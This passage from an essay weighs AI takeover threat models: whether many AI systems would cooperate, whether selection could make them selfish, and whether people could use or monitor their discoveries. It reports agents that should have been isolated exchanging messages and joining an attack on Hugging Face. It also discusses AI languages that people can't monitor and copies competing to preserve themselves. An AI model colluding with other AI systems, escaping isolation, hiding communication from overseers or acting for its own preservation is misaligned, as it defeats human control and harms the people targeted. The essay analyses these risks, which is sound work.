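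Even so, Boudry and Friederich seem right that competition does not automatically produce selfishness. They agree with Hendrycks that if advanced AI systems went "feral" and reproduced without human supervision, natural selection could act on them much as it does on wild animals, and they think this would be a grave danger. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how likely people are to lose control of AI reproduction.

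### Would the systems cooperate?

A large number of AI systems isn't a single force unless they act together. Many now work for competing companies, and an AI that manages a bank's security works against an AI trying to rob the bank. Some systems might side with people against other systems, as the Tlaxcalans sided with the Spaniards against the Aztecs.

Copies of the same model may cooperate more easily because they have the same dispositions and can predict one another well. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined an attack on the company Hugging Face. But similarity doesn't guarantee cooperation. Two copies that want the same company to win will cooperate, but they will compete if they want different companies to win, or if each wants to preserve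 itself and there is only one computer to run on.

Hendrycks's claims about selfishness and collective intelligence are also in tension. If natural selection makes AI systems selfish, it should make them selfish towards one another, and he warns that it could leave them in perpetual conflict. Selfish agents can still trade and form alliances, as people do, but they would have to put some of their effort into guarding against cheating and would have a reason to keep their best techniques to themselves.

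People came to dominate gorillas without acting together. AI systems could similarly take over most of what matters to people while competing among themselves. Without cooperation, however, they could not easily give any one system a decisive strategic advantage.

### Whose know-how would it be?

Gorillas can't use human know-how, but people might be able to use what AI systems discover. Each discovery would then strengthen humans as well as the AI systems.

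In a 2025 article in *Science*, Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue that large models are better understood as a cultural and social technology than as intelligent agents that may one day replace people. Like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, the models let people use what others have learned. A market price summarises what many buyers and sellers know, and a language model summarises a vast amount of what people have written. On this view, a thousand copies of a model are more like a thousand copies of an encyclopedia than a rival civilisation, and the important questions are who benefits from the technology and who loses.

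An encyclopedia is a good comparison for a model that answers questions from what it has read. The comparison fits less well when agents run experiments, keep what works and pass it to other agents, as in the studies by Weng and colleagues and Wen and colleagues. Those agents started from human knowledge and worked on problems that people had chosen, but they produced techniques that weren't in their models' training text.

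People built markets and bureaucracies for human purposes, but both can produce results that nobody wants and that no individual can easily prevent. Classing AI with them as a cultural technology therefore leaves open whether people will stay in control of it.

AI systems have no property, so most of what they discover now goes to people, but their discoveries may become harder to understand. Wen and colleagues found most of their agents' ideas simple and intuitive, but described a few as "alien". *GlossoGen* warns that AI systems could develop languages that people can't monitor. Many of the languages in its experiments look inscrutable at first glance, although new agents can learn them.

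People can already make little use of the know-how in a model's weights, because nobody can read it directly. Developers can copy it exactly from one machine to another, but a person can't learn it that way. If AI systems kept most of what they learned in this form, their accumulated knowledge would diverge from human knowledge even without secrecy or conflict.

People can also read the written records that AI agents use. Liu's agents did best when each could consult the complete record of what earlier agents had seen and done, so developers have a practical reason to keep such records, besides wanting to know what their systems are doing. With tens of thousands of agents, though, people would need other AI systems to search the records and explain them.
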